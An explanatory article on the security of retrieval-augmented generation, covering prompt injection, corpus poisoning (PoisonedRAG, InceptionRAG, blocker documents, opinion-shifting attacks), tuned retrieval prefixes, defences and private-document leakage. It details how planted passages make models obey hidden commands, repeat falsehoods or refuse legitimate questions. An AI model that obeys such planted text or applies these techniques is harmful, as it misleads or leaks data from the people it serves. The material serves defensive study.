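# Security of single-shot retrieval-augmented generation, and how it differs from securing agents that can act

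## How a single-shot retrieval pipeline works and whom it has to trust

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Before the model produces anything, ordinary software searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and puts what it finds in the prompt, the text the model continues. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Facebook introduced the method in 2020 because models on their own produce plausible falsehoods and lack information newer than their training data. RAG also lets a company get answers from private documents without retraining a model on them.

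In the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation, the single-shot pipeline, a program retrieves once, calls the model once and stops, following an order the developer fixed in code. Drawing on retrieved documents makes the method useful but also creates its security problem. Anyone who can get a document into the corpus can influence an answer, and anyone who can ask a question can draw on documents that other people wrote. If the model can also send email or run code, a planted document can trigger those actions as well as spoil an answer, so the protections have to change.

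### One question, from the inbox to the screen

Suppose a company gives its employees an assistant for internal questions. For each question, the assistant searches the shared drive and the staff's incoming email and retrieves five passages. An employee who cannot log in asks which number to call for a password reset. The right number is in the IT department's handbook on the shared drive. The corpus also includes an email about password resets that someone outside the company sent last week.

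During ingestion, long before a user asks a question, a program copies each new file and message into the assistant's store and extracts the text. Nobody approves the documents one by one, and the mail server accepts messages from anywhere, so an outsider can add to the corpus without an account or a break-in. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) places one of two essential trust boundaries here, because an attacker may control the incoming documents and those documents persist in storage.

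Software next splits every document into passages, which the system stores and retrieves as units. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in passage size, since long passages blur the central idea and short ones break up the meaning. Splitting also affects trust, because a passage from the middle of an email does not show who wrote it unless the code copies the sender's address into each passage.

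A separate model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When the question arrives, the same model embeds that too, and the system compares the question's embedding *q* with each passage's embedding *p*. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$
\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}
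$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of the two vectors, so the score depends only on the angle between them and runs from −1 to 1. With two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Top-*k* retrieval returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, and here *k* is five. Many systems add a reranker, another model that compares the question with the top candidates more closely and reorders them.

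The formula doesn't account for author, date or truth, so the outsider's email is ranked the same way as the IT handbook. Attackers can tailor their text to this ranking, and Nouyep and colleagues cite tests in which they often succeed, but suppose that here the email simply ranks third.

Code now joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's question and the five passages into a single prompt. Nouyep and colleagues put their other trust boundary here, because from this point anything the attacker wrote can directly affect the output. The model generates an answer and a chat window displays it. The display needs care too, since a window that loads images or links from the answer can send data out of the company.

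### No wall between instructions and data

Older software has a version of this problem called SQL injection. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. An attacker types a piece of SQL into, say, the name field of a web form, and a careless program pastes it into its own command, which the database executes. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with gaps in it and supplying the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as an instruction. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology likened the weakness of language models to the one behind SQL injection, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

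In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two leads web developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently by design, but inside a language model there is, in his words, "only ever 'next token'". Techniques that highlight the data or train the model to prioritize instructions try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

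The two institutions agree about the cause but disagree about how far the analogy extends. David C seems right about the remedy. A database can determine what a command means before it processes the values, but a language model computes its answer from the whole prompt. The answer is useful only if the retrieved passages influence it, so no one can simply remove that influence. He also claims that prompt injection may never be fully curable, which is a forecast rather than something he has proved.

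Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the missing boundary a definition. Their idealised model *g* takes an instruction *s* and some data *d* and returns a probability distribution over outputs. They add a short probe *x*, itself worded as a task, once to the data and once to the instruction, and compare the results:

$$
\operatorname{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)
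$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and the expectation averages over examples drawn from a distribution *p*. A model that kept instructions and data apart would carry out the probe when it appears in the instruction and only process it when it appears in the data, so its score would be high. A model that concatenates its two inputs receives the same text both times, so it scores zero.

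To estimate the score from outputs alone, they look for a giveaway word. In one of their 9,160 test items, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the text also contains a request to name a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the request. No model they tested achieved high separation, and rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made it less useful. Those models are now old, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the tags marking who supplied which text do not act as a reliable boundary inside more recent models either. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

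### Injected commands and planted falsehoods

Prompt injection exploits this gap. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user, such as an employee who types a request meant to override the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user or developer had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. David C gives the example of a job applicant who puts hidden text in a CV telling a recruiter's screening software to approve it. The user is usually innocent in such cases and, as NIST notes, is often the one harmed.

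Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text where a system will retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for example by email. The outsider's message to the company has elements of both, because the sender delivers it to a mailbox but the system retrieves it only when somebody asks about passwords.

Now suppose that the email contains no instruction, only an ordinary sentence giving a wrong number for the help desk, one that the outsider answers. Even a model with a perfect separation score, which never confuses data with instructions, could repeat the number, because its job is to use the passages as information. Corpus poisoning means planting or altering documents so that the system retrieves them and answers wrongly, and it can work through a hidden command or a plain falsehood. Either kind of text must first reach the top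 five passages. A defence against commands does not stop the falsehood, which has to be caught by checking where a claim comes from or whether other documents agree with it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that general model defences, such as detecting injections or training a model to behave better, do not by themselves prevent corpus poisoning or the extraction of private documents.

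### Who can attack, and what they are after

The attackers worth planning for differ in what they can write, ask and see.

| Attacker | Can write | Can ask | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside author | Emails to staff; files or web pages that staff save to the drive | Nothing | No answers, unless the system leaks them |
| Insider | Files on the shared drive; internal email | Any question | Answers, and documents open to that employee |
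| Curious user | Only questions | Any question, many times over | Answers and any sources displayed with them |
| Compromised supplier | The language model, the embedding model or the software that reads documents | Usually nothing | Whatever passes through the supplied component |

NIST's terms fit the table fairly well. The outside author and the insider both have "resource control", the power to change documents that a model takes in at runtime. Anyone with a login has "query access". A supplier may have "model control", the power to alter the model's internal parameters. NIST warns that a purchased model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on, and that the backdoor can persist even after the customer trains the model further.

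*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) classifies adversaries by their access to the model and, separately, by what they already know, which may come from an insider's leak, overlapping data or a similar system elsewhere. A former employee emailing from a private address has no more access than a stranger, but she remembers the IT handbook's wording. A passage she writes in similar words will tend to score higher for the questions the handbook answers.

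Researchers have given these attackers unequal attention. Of the 64 works in the survey by Xu and colleagues that mainly present attacks, 42 study attacks that begin by planting content before retrieval, and 16 study attacks that extract private knowledge by asking for it. Only five study attacks that begin by manipulating the query, the ranking or the retriever itself, a category that includes tampering by a supplier of the search model. The small number of papers in this category is weak evidence of how likely such attacks are.

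The company has the usual three security goals of integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity means that answers are correct, so the wrong help-desk number violates it. Availability means that the assistant works, and planted text can undermine this by making the model refuse legitimate questions. Confidentiality means keeping documents from people who have no right to them. This is difficult in a RAG system because the system may use some content to support an answer but must not reveal it beyond what a disclosure policy allows. Xu and colleagues call such content protected knowledge.

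### Borrowed authority

The curious user can make the pipeline a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The systems architect Norm Hardy described an example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer who had no right to touch those records gave their file name as the place for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and no way to keep them apart.

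The staff assistant is open to the same mistake. If it searches the whole index for every user, it uses the company's right to read the payroll folder even when a trainee asks about pay. Hardy's remedy was to make the program present, with each request, the specific authority that covers it. Retrieval code can do something similar by searching only the documents the user may read, but the model itself has no such mechanism. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the effects a confused model can have.

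How much that is depends on what chooses the next step and what the output can cause. In a retrieval-only system, the model can produce text for a reader but cannot call tools or change anything. The staff assistant is one such system, and its single-shot design also means that code chooses every step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) calls systems that follow predefined code paths "workflows" and reserves "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. In an agent, the model chooses tool calls (requests that software carries out, such as sending an email or running code), sees their results and continues in a loop. Some designs fall in between, such as a fixed program that ends by sending an email. The difference in consequences matters even without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues gave a model the role of an email client and asked it to summarise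 some messages, one of which asked its human recipient for a confirmation. The model's output included a call to send the confirmation. A retrieval-only system would only have displayed that call as text, whereas a system with a mail tool would have sent the email.

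## How a planted document is retrieved and changes the answer

The outsider's email about password resets affects nobody until two things happen. The search has to place it among the five passages for somebody's question, and the model then has to repeat what it claims or do what it commands. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, wrote the attacker's aim as a product of two probabilities, which in simplified form is

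$$
P(\text{success}) = P(R)\times P(A\mid R)
$$

Here *R* is the event that the planted passage ranks in the top *k*, and *A* is the event that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor covers only cases where the passage reached the prompt. The formula leaves out the rare case where the model gives the same wrong answer without the passage.

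Suppose that 100 employees ask about password resets, each in their own words. The email reaches the top five for 60 of them, and the model repeats the wrong number to half of those, so the attack succeeds 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5). An attacker who rewords the email so that it ranks in the top five for 95 of the 100 questions raises the success rate to 47.5% (0.95 × 0.5). If the IT department publishes several more pages with the right number, both factors may fall, because more pages compete for the top five places and the model sees more passages that contradict the email. If the factors fall to 0.3 and 0.2, the attack succeeds 6% of the time.

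### Reaching the top five

Much of the early work on indirect prompt injection did not test retrieval. Researchers put the hostile text straight into the prompt, or had the user ask about the latest email when that email was the hostile one. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) measured how often planted text is retrieved. The experiment used 11 public collections from BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks. The collections ranged from 26,000 scientific abstracts to 8.8 million web passages. For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers planted one item containing a command to give the same fixed answer to any question, then checked whether the item appeared in the top five results.

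The retriever never returned the command on its own, on any of the 11 collections. An order to disregard other information has little in common with a question about pensions or proteins, so its embedding is far from the question's. Earlier attacks copied the user's question in front of the planted text to get around this. That helped on some collections, but on ArguAna, where each query is an argument of nearly 200 words, it succeeded only about 20% of the time. A prefix of five to ten tokens that a program had tuned to the question did much better, with near-perfect results on seven collections. On ArguAna and on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the success rate typically passed 80% once the prefix had about 15 tokens.

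To tune a prefix, the attacker must know or guess the question and must be able to send text to the embedding model, but need not see the corpus. Write *E* for the embedding model, *q* for the question, *D* for the planted command and *x* for the prefix. The program looks for a prefix that makes the following score as high as possible, where the double bar joins two pieces of text:

$$
f(x)=\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,D)\big)
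$$

The search can't try every prefix, because ten tokens drawn from a vocabulary of tens of thousands allow too many combinations. Instead, it samples prefixes at random, scores them, and makes the tokens of the best ones more likely in the next round. Chang and colleagues prove that this method gets close to the best prefix in few rounds, provided that each token contributes separately to the score. Real embedding models only roughly satisfy that assumption, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. A search took at most 150,000 requests to the embedding model. It cost $0.21 per question with commercial models from OpenAI or Voyage AI and at most $0.76 with one from Alibaba, which is too little to deter an attacker.

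### Why relevant documents matter more than the size of the corpus

A planted item doesn't have to outscore the whole corpus. It enters the top *k* when

$$
f(x) > s_k(q)
$$

where *s<sub>k</sub>(q)* is the score of the *k*-th best legitimate document for that question. Chang and colleagues call this threshold the corpus competition level. Adding a million documents on other subjects leaves it where it was, whereas adding five good answers to the question can raise it a great deal.

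Their results fit this account. The attack almost always succeeded on FEVER, a fact-checking collection of 5.4 million documents, while ArguAna, with only 87,000, was among the hardest to attack. On the medical collection NFCorpus, the threshold averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it was about 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. Zou and colleagues found something similar with a different attack. Their success rate on the same questions fell from 97% to 95% when they moved from a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages to one of 21 million.

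The company's IT handbook may have only one entry on password resets, so the fifth-best legitimate passage is about something else, perhaps printer accounts, and the outsider's document has a low score to beat. A question about travel expenses is harder to target because staff have written 200 emails on the subject. Obscure questions with one right source are therefore the most exposed, and they are also the questions for which employees most need a search tool.

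Using a better embedding model did not stop the attack. Chang and colleagues tried eight, from small open models to commercial services, and the planted item reached the top five results for every question on seven of them and for 90% of questions on OpenAI's. However, they compared the models on only one collection of financial questions and ran the 11-collection test with only one embedding model, so the two experiments do not cover all 88 combinations of model and collection.

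### Defences at the retrieval step, and the limits of the test

Chang and colleagues also tested three defences against attackers who adapt to them. One of these, paraphrasing, rewords the user's question before the search, so that a prefix tuned to the original wording may no longer match. On most collections it cut the attack's top-five rate by less than 10%, and an attacker who tuned the prefix to several paraphrases at once reversed the entire drop. Paraphrasing also lowered the success of Zou and colleagues' planted passages on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, from 97% to only 87%. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reworded each question five ways, both of their planted passages still reached the top ten in 99.9% of cases on average.

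Perplexity filtering flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model rates as improbable. The planted items did score higher than ordinary documents, because a tuned prefix is a string of ill-matched words, but one simple change to the planted text brought its perplexity below that of the clean documents. Random masking, which blanks out tokens to disrupt the prefix, had a negligible effect because a few surviving tokens are often enough. When Chang and colleagues scattered the prefix's tokens randomly through the text, five of the eight embedding models still placed the item in the top five at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's model did so only 6% of the time because it is more sensitive to word position, but the researchers expect that an attacker could tune the tokens in their scattered positions.

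The attack is weaker when the attacker guesses the wrong embedding model. Prefixes tuned on any of the other seven models reached the top five results with OpenAI's model for at most 30% of questions. Prefixes tuned on OpenAI's model did so for an average of 74% of questions across all eight models, including OpenAI's own. Keeping the choice of model private may slow an attacker down, although only a handful of embedding models are in wide use and trying several takes little effort.

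A larger gap is that Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search. Many companies use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, or add a reranker. A string of tokens tuned to fool one embedding model might do badly against either of these. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reranking against their own attack and judged it inadequate, but that attack plants readable, on-topic documents, which a reranker is less likely to demote.

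### From the prompt to the answer

Getting into the prompt is only half the job, although Chang and colleagues found that their planted text often hijacked complete RAG systems and agents too. PoisonedRAG remains the reference experiment on what happens next when the planted text is a plain falsehood. Its passage has two parts, joined end to end:

$$
P = S \oplus I
$$

The part *I* is a false statement of about 30 words that supports the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write it, then checked that a model given *I* as its only source would produce that answer. On average this took fewer than three attempts. The part *S* is meant to get the passage retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the search model uses the question itself as *S*, since no text resembles a question more closely. An attacker who has the search model's internal parameters can tune *S* further, but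 the gain was small.

PoisonedRAG tested the attack on 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections. For each question, the attacker chose a wrong answer and planted five passages to promote it. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the main model was Google's PaLM 2. On Natural Questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Without an attack, it answered 70% of those questions correctly.

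Their comparison with cruder attacks, on the same questions, separates the two conditions:

| What the planted text contained | Share of the top five that was planted | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question and nothing else | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless characters tuned for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| Characters tuned to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
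| The question and the false statement | 96% | 97% |

Text that meets only one condition has almost no effect, though the false statement is a partial exception. Without a prefix, it filled about half the retrieved places and still changed 69% of the answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, it filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time. The false statement can be retrieved on its own because it already resembles the question. A lie about the help desk's number, for example, has to mention the help desk and its number. A command to ignore other sources doesn't resemble the question, so it never reaches the top five without a prefix.

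The 97% also owes a great deal to the set-up. With five passages planted and five retrieved, the model almost never saw a true one. When an attacker plants *m* passages, the formula from the start of this section becomes a sum over the number *J* that reach the prompt:

$$
P(\text{success})=\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(J=j)\;P(A\mid J=j)
$$

Suppose the outsider sends two emails, and both reach the top five for 40% of questions while only one does for another 40%. If the model repeats the wrong number 80% of the time when it sees both emails and 50% of the time when it sees one, the attack succeeds for 52% of questions (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.52). Zou and colleagues likewise found that success was lower when most of the five passages were clean and very high once more than three were planted. When Chang and colleagues reran the method with a single planted passage and a small open model, Llama 2 7B,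 it succeeded 58% of the time. That rate is still alarming for one document among millions, but it is far below 97%.

### Newer models and fuller corpora

The PoisonedRAG experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which Google has since withdrawn. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 published attacks on a common test. PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. Its success rate ranged from 54% to 76% across ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4.

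The researchers attribute the drop from 97% to differences in the language models. That is plausible, but they also used different questions and had a model judge the answers, whereas Zou and colleagues checked whether each answer contained the attacker's text. The range across the ten models is more informative because everything else stayed the same, and it shows no sign that the more capable models of early 2025 were safe.

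They then expanded each collection with more passages that state the correct answer. In the original version of Natural Questions, the top five results usually include only one such passage. For each of three attacks, the table gives the share of the top five that was planted, then the success rate.

| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False document (PoisonedRAG) | 96%, then 62% | 48%, then 11% | 19%, then 3% |
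| Embedded command | 91%, then 94% | 20%, then 16% | 8%, then 8% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger variant | 95%, then 88% | 40%, then 50% | 17%, then 20% |

Both probabilities fall, as they did in the example of the extra IT pages. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG's passages still filled nearly half the places but changed only 11% of the answers, so the true passages retrieved with them must have determined the answer most of the time. CorruptRAG's passages filled fewer places but succeeded more than four times as often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG for an attacker who can plant only one text per question, so each text must be persuasive even alongside passages that contradict it.

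The expansions are therefore less reassuring than they first appear. They protect facts that many documents repeat, such as the date of a famous battle. A company seldom has ten independent pages on its help-desk number, so its corpus is more like the original version. Retrieving more passages per question doesn't make up for this shortage. On the original corpus, most attacks worked about as well with 30 passages as with five, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant.

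InceptionRAG, from 2026, tested a harder case for the attacker, with only two planted passages among ten retrieved. It splits the false claim between them. In the company example, one document would give the outsider's number as that of the "service desk", and another would mention that the service desk and the help desk are the same team. Neither document states the false answer, but a model that combines them will infer it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report 88% success on Natural Questions, against 32% for PoisonedRAG under the same conditions. In the 2025 benchmark, PoisonedRAG reached 76% on a Gemini 2.0 model when planted passages could fill every place in the prompt, so the share of the context that is planted appears to matter at least as much as the model's generation.

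The attack that reached 88% appends short phrases that make the passages sound authoritative, some of them worded as instructions to the model, and the attacker can try up to 25 variants per question while watching the system's answers. Success was 42% without the phrases, 50% with randomly chosen phrases, and 50% with the best all-purpose phrases and no retries. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from retrying with feedback, which an outside author who never sees an answer can't do. On MS MARCO, a single try succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 83% with retries.

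Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because the attack depends on the model connecting the two passages. Llama 2 7B gave the attacker's answer less often (46%) than Gemini. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model with no special training in reasoning, gave it 80% of the time, and the much newer Grok 4 Fast Reasoning 84%, so the trend is weak. These experiments show that several successive generations of models shared the weakness, but none covers the leading models of autumn 2026, so they can't provide a current success rate.

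### Commands, refusals and opinions

A planted passage can have four effects, which include supplying a false fact and getting the model to obey an instruction. In Zou and colleagues' experiments on Natural Questions, commands to give a particular answer succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 97% for false documents. In the 2025 benchmark, however, commands beat false documents on all ten models. Part of the reason is that commands were retrieved more often, filling 73% of the top five places in the earlier test and 91% in the later one. Results from the expanded corpora suggest that commands are also more effective once retrieved. In the medium expansion, commands held 20% of the places and changed 16% of the answers, while PoisonedRAG's false documents held 48% of the places and changed 11%.

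Resisting embedded commands also takes different strengths from resisting false documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed embedded commands 65% of the time, while eight of the other nine models did so at least 90% of the time. It followed false documents 56% of the time, which was unremarkable among the models.

An attacker may also want to stop the system from answering. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted a single "blocker" document per question, which made the system reply that it lacked the information or that an answer would be unsafe or misleading. An employee with something to hide might use one to block answers about customer complaints. As in PoisonedRAG, one part of the document gets it retrieved. This worked over 97% of the time, and the blocker was never retrieved for other questions. A search program adjusts the other part by trial and error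 until the system's reply resembles a refusal.

Across six small open models and two collections, the blockers stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered, even though the other four passages in the prompt were clean. Larger commercial models were tested on only ten questions each, too few to support firm conclusions. The attack blocked three questions on GPT-4o-mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the 2025 benchmark, the same method blocked between 29% and 64% of questions across the ten newer models, which is better evidence that it still works.

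To tune a blocker, though, the attacker has to edit the document, ask the question and read the reply about 5,000 times, by a rough calculation from the published averages. An insider could do that if nobody noticed the traffic. An outside author could tune the blocker on a private copy of the system, but blockers tuned on one small model stopped at most 19% of questions on another. A plain instruction to refuse doesn't need this tuning, and it stopped up to 90% of questions on some of the small models but as few as 5% on others.

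Shafran and colleagues point out that people rarely investigate a refusal. Someone who dials a wrong phone number discovers the error, but a refusal contains no claim to check, and language models decline to answer so often that one more refusal looks normal. The researchers also found that models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark were easier to jam, and they suggest that blocker documents exploit the caution that raises those scores.

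Some attacks aim to block every question that contains a chosen word, such as a company's name. Zhang, Xin and colleagues benchmarked three published methods of this kind on Natural Questions, which succeeded 99%, 35% and 0% of the time. The last two did far worse than originally reported, although the researchers say they reproduced the methods faithfully. This is a reason for caution about any attack that only its inventors have tested.

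The fourth effect is a shift of opinion across many questions. The planted passages in the experiments above each target one question with one right answer. Gong and colleagues instead chose a topic, a set of questions *Q* about it and a side, for or against, and tried to maximise the share of answers that came out on that side:

$$
\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{stance of the answer to } q = \text{target stance}\big]
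$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the answer takes the chosen side and 0 otherwise. The attacker starts with a document that already argues for that side. A language model adds mentions of the subjects the questions cover, while keeping the document's position and most of its wording. An optimiser adds a short string that makes the document rank higher. The document need not contain anything false. The system is meant to weigh several views, and the attacker changes which views reach the prompt.

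Gong and colleagues measure how far the answers moved as "stance variation" and report an average of 0.5 across four subject areas. In a user experiment, participants' positions on controversial topics shifted by more than 16% after they used the manipulated system. These results come from one team, and the user study gives little evidence about whether the change would last. *FlippedRAG* (2025) reports related evidence from single controversial questions. Its attack uses the documents the system returns to build an approximate copy of the hidden search model, then tunes documents on that copy. Both attacks require the attacker to query the system and see its sources, as users of many public search assistants can.

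This effect may be the hardest to detect, because there is no correct answer to check the output against. A reader who asks whether governments should regulate genetic testing, and gets a well-sourced argument against it, cannot tell that an argument in favour would have ranked fourth in the retrieval results a week earlier.

### Why a false document is harder to spot than a command

An embedded command is out of place in an ordinary document, such as an email about passwords, because it addresses the program reading it and mentions answers or instructions. Software can look for those features in the text alone. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught most injected commands with few false alarms, although attackers who know the detector can disguise a command.

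The IT handbook and the outsider's document can give the help desk's number in sentences that are identical except for the digits. A detector therefore can't identify the false one from its grammar, tone or vocabulary. It would need the correct number for comparison, and a company that could supply that number would have little need to search for it.

In tests, filters that look only at the text have done poorly at separating planted passages from clean ones. When Zou and colleagues set a perplexity filter to catch most of their planted passages, it also flagged a large share of the clean ones, because GPT-4 writes as smoothly as most people and the question placed before its text is normal English. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because the five passages for each question were worded differently. In the 2025 benchmark, a perplexity filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success only from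 62% to 60%, and a filter based on the size of the embedding reduced it to 61%. PoisonedRAG passages are unusual in opening with the user's exact question, but entries on pages of frequently asked questions can open the same way.

The evidence that a document is false therefore lies mostly outside it, in who sent it, when it arrived and whether it matches other documents. The outsider's number conflicts with the handbook's, and a program that compares the retrieved passages could detect the conflict without knowing which number is right. InceptionRAG also makes this conflict harder to detect by splitting the falsehood across documents. One document gives a number for the "service desk", which contradicts nothing in the handbook, and another says the two desks are the same but contains no number to check.

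## How private documents leak to the person asking

Suppose a trainee asks the staff assistant what the company pays its regional managers. The assistant lists three salaries from a payroll spreadsheet that she doesn't have permission to open on the shared drive. She got them without planting a document or wording her question to manipulate the assistant.

The assistant acts as a confused deputy because it searches on the user's behalf with the broad access that the indexing program needed. Private details can leak even when the question isn't about anything secret. *RAG Security and Privacy* gives the example of a medical assistant that is asked about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes identifiable details from a patient's confidential file in its answer.

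### Where to check permission

The company can filter by permission before the search or after it, or it can tell the model to keep secrets. Write *C* for the corpus and *A(u)* for the passages that user *u* may read. The two filters are then

$$
R_{\text{before}}(q,u)=\operatorname*{top\text{-}k}_{p\in A(u)}\cos(q,p)
\qquad
R_{\text{after}}(q,u)=\Big(\operatorname*{top\text{-}k}_{p\in C}\cos(q,p)\Big)\cap A(u)
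$$

With the first filter, the search excludes the payroll spreadsheet when the trainee asks. With the second, the search ranks everything, and code removes the forbidden passages before it builds the prompt. Both are access control, because code compares the trainee's login with the file's permissions and decides before the model receives any text. The model can't repeat a salary that isn't in its prompt, however she words her question. The identity has to come from the login, since anyone can type "I work in payroll" into a question.

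The third option puts the spreadsheet in the prompt and adds a sentence telling the model not to reveal it. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an instruction of this kind on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, against users who asked it to copy out its context. The share of the original text that users could reconstruct fell from 88.9% to 87.6%. The researchers also changed how the model encodes the positions of its inputs, so that it treated the question and the documents as one group, separate from the system prompt. This change alone lowered the share to 58%, and both measures together lowered it to 52%. Since users could still recover about half the text, these measures may be worth adding to a system that already has access control, but they can't replace it.

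Filtering after retrieval can leave the model with too few passages to answer the question. Suppose the trainee may read 10% of the passages, spread evenly through the corpus. Of the five passages retrieved, an average of 0.5 pass the filter, and 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power) none do. The code could fetch 50 passages and keep the best five that she may read, but in practice the passages she may read aren't spread evenly. For a question about pay, the retriever ranks the payroll files highest, so the filter removes most of the 50 passages. It may remove them all if the public page on salary bands ranks too low to be among them.

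Filtering out files after retrieval can also reveal that they exist. If the assistant can answer questions about staffing in every office except Leeds, an employee there may guess that hidden files about the office filled the top search results. A notice that the system withheld four results would confirm it. Filtering before retrieval avoids both problems, because hidden files then affect neither the ranking nor the number of results. It can be slower or less accurate on large collections, since many vector databases find close matches by moving between similar records, and a strict filter removes many of the records along the way. Systems that follow links between records need to repeat the permission check at each link. Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot that does this, so that a record the user may read doesn't lead to one she may not.

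### Old permissions, deleted files and shared indexes

Either filter is only as current as the permissions it uses. If the index copies them from the shared drive each night, an employee who leaves the HR department at nine in the morning immediately loses access to the payroll folder, but the assistant keeps answering the employee's questions from it until the next copy. Checking the drive's current permissions for each of the final five passages closes the gap but adds five lookups per question. A company can combine the two by filtering the search with the copied permissions and then checking the few remaining passages against the drive.

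Deleting a file from the drive doesn't delete the passages and embeddings that the ingestion program made from it. The program has to find and remove them, and it can do that only if every passage carries the identifier of its file. Saved answers built from the file have to be removed in the same way. Some systems save the answers to common questions and reuse them to save money. If an HR manager asked first, the trainee could receive an answer built from files she can't open. The saved answer bypasses both filters unless the system stores it with the permissions of the documents behind it.

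A leak is more serious when a software firm runs one assistant for many customers. The firm may keep all their documents in one index and label each passage with its owner. A single query written without the label filter searches every customer's files. If each customer has a separate index with its own credentials, the same programming mistake produces an error or an empty result. When a shared index is filtered only after retrieval, one customer's documents can also push another's out of the top five results, even if the filter works perfectly.

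Some companies instead remove names and other personal details from the text. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on RAG and privacy, that it matters at which stage this is done. Removing the details before indexing protects every later step, but if the search needs a person's name to find her file, the removal has to come after retrieval.

### Copying passages by asking for them

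Permission to read an answer isn't permission to take the collection. A publisher, a clinic or a vendor of technical support may let any customer ask questions and still want to keep the underlying documents. Here the attacker is a user whom the access rules let in. (An outsider with no login would have to plant text and get the answer sent out, which is a different attack.)

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the query for such an attack from two parts, much as PoisonedRAG builds its planted passages. One part steers the search towards some region of the corpus, and the other tells the model to repeat what it has received. They tested the attack on about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and on 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors, retrieving two documents per query.

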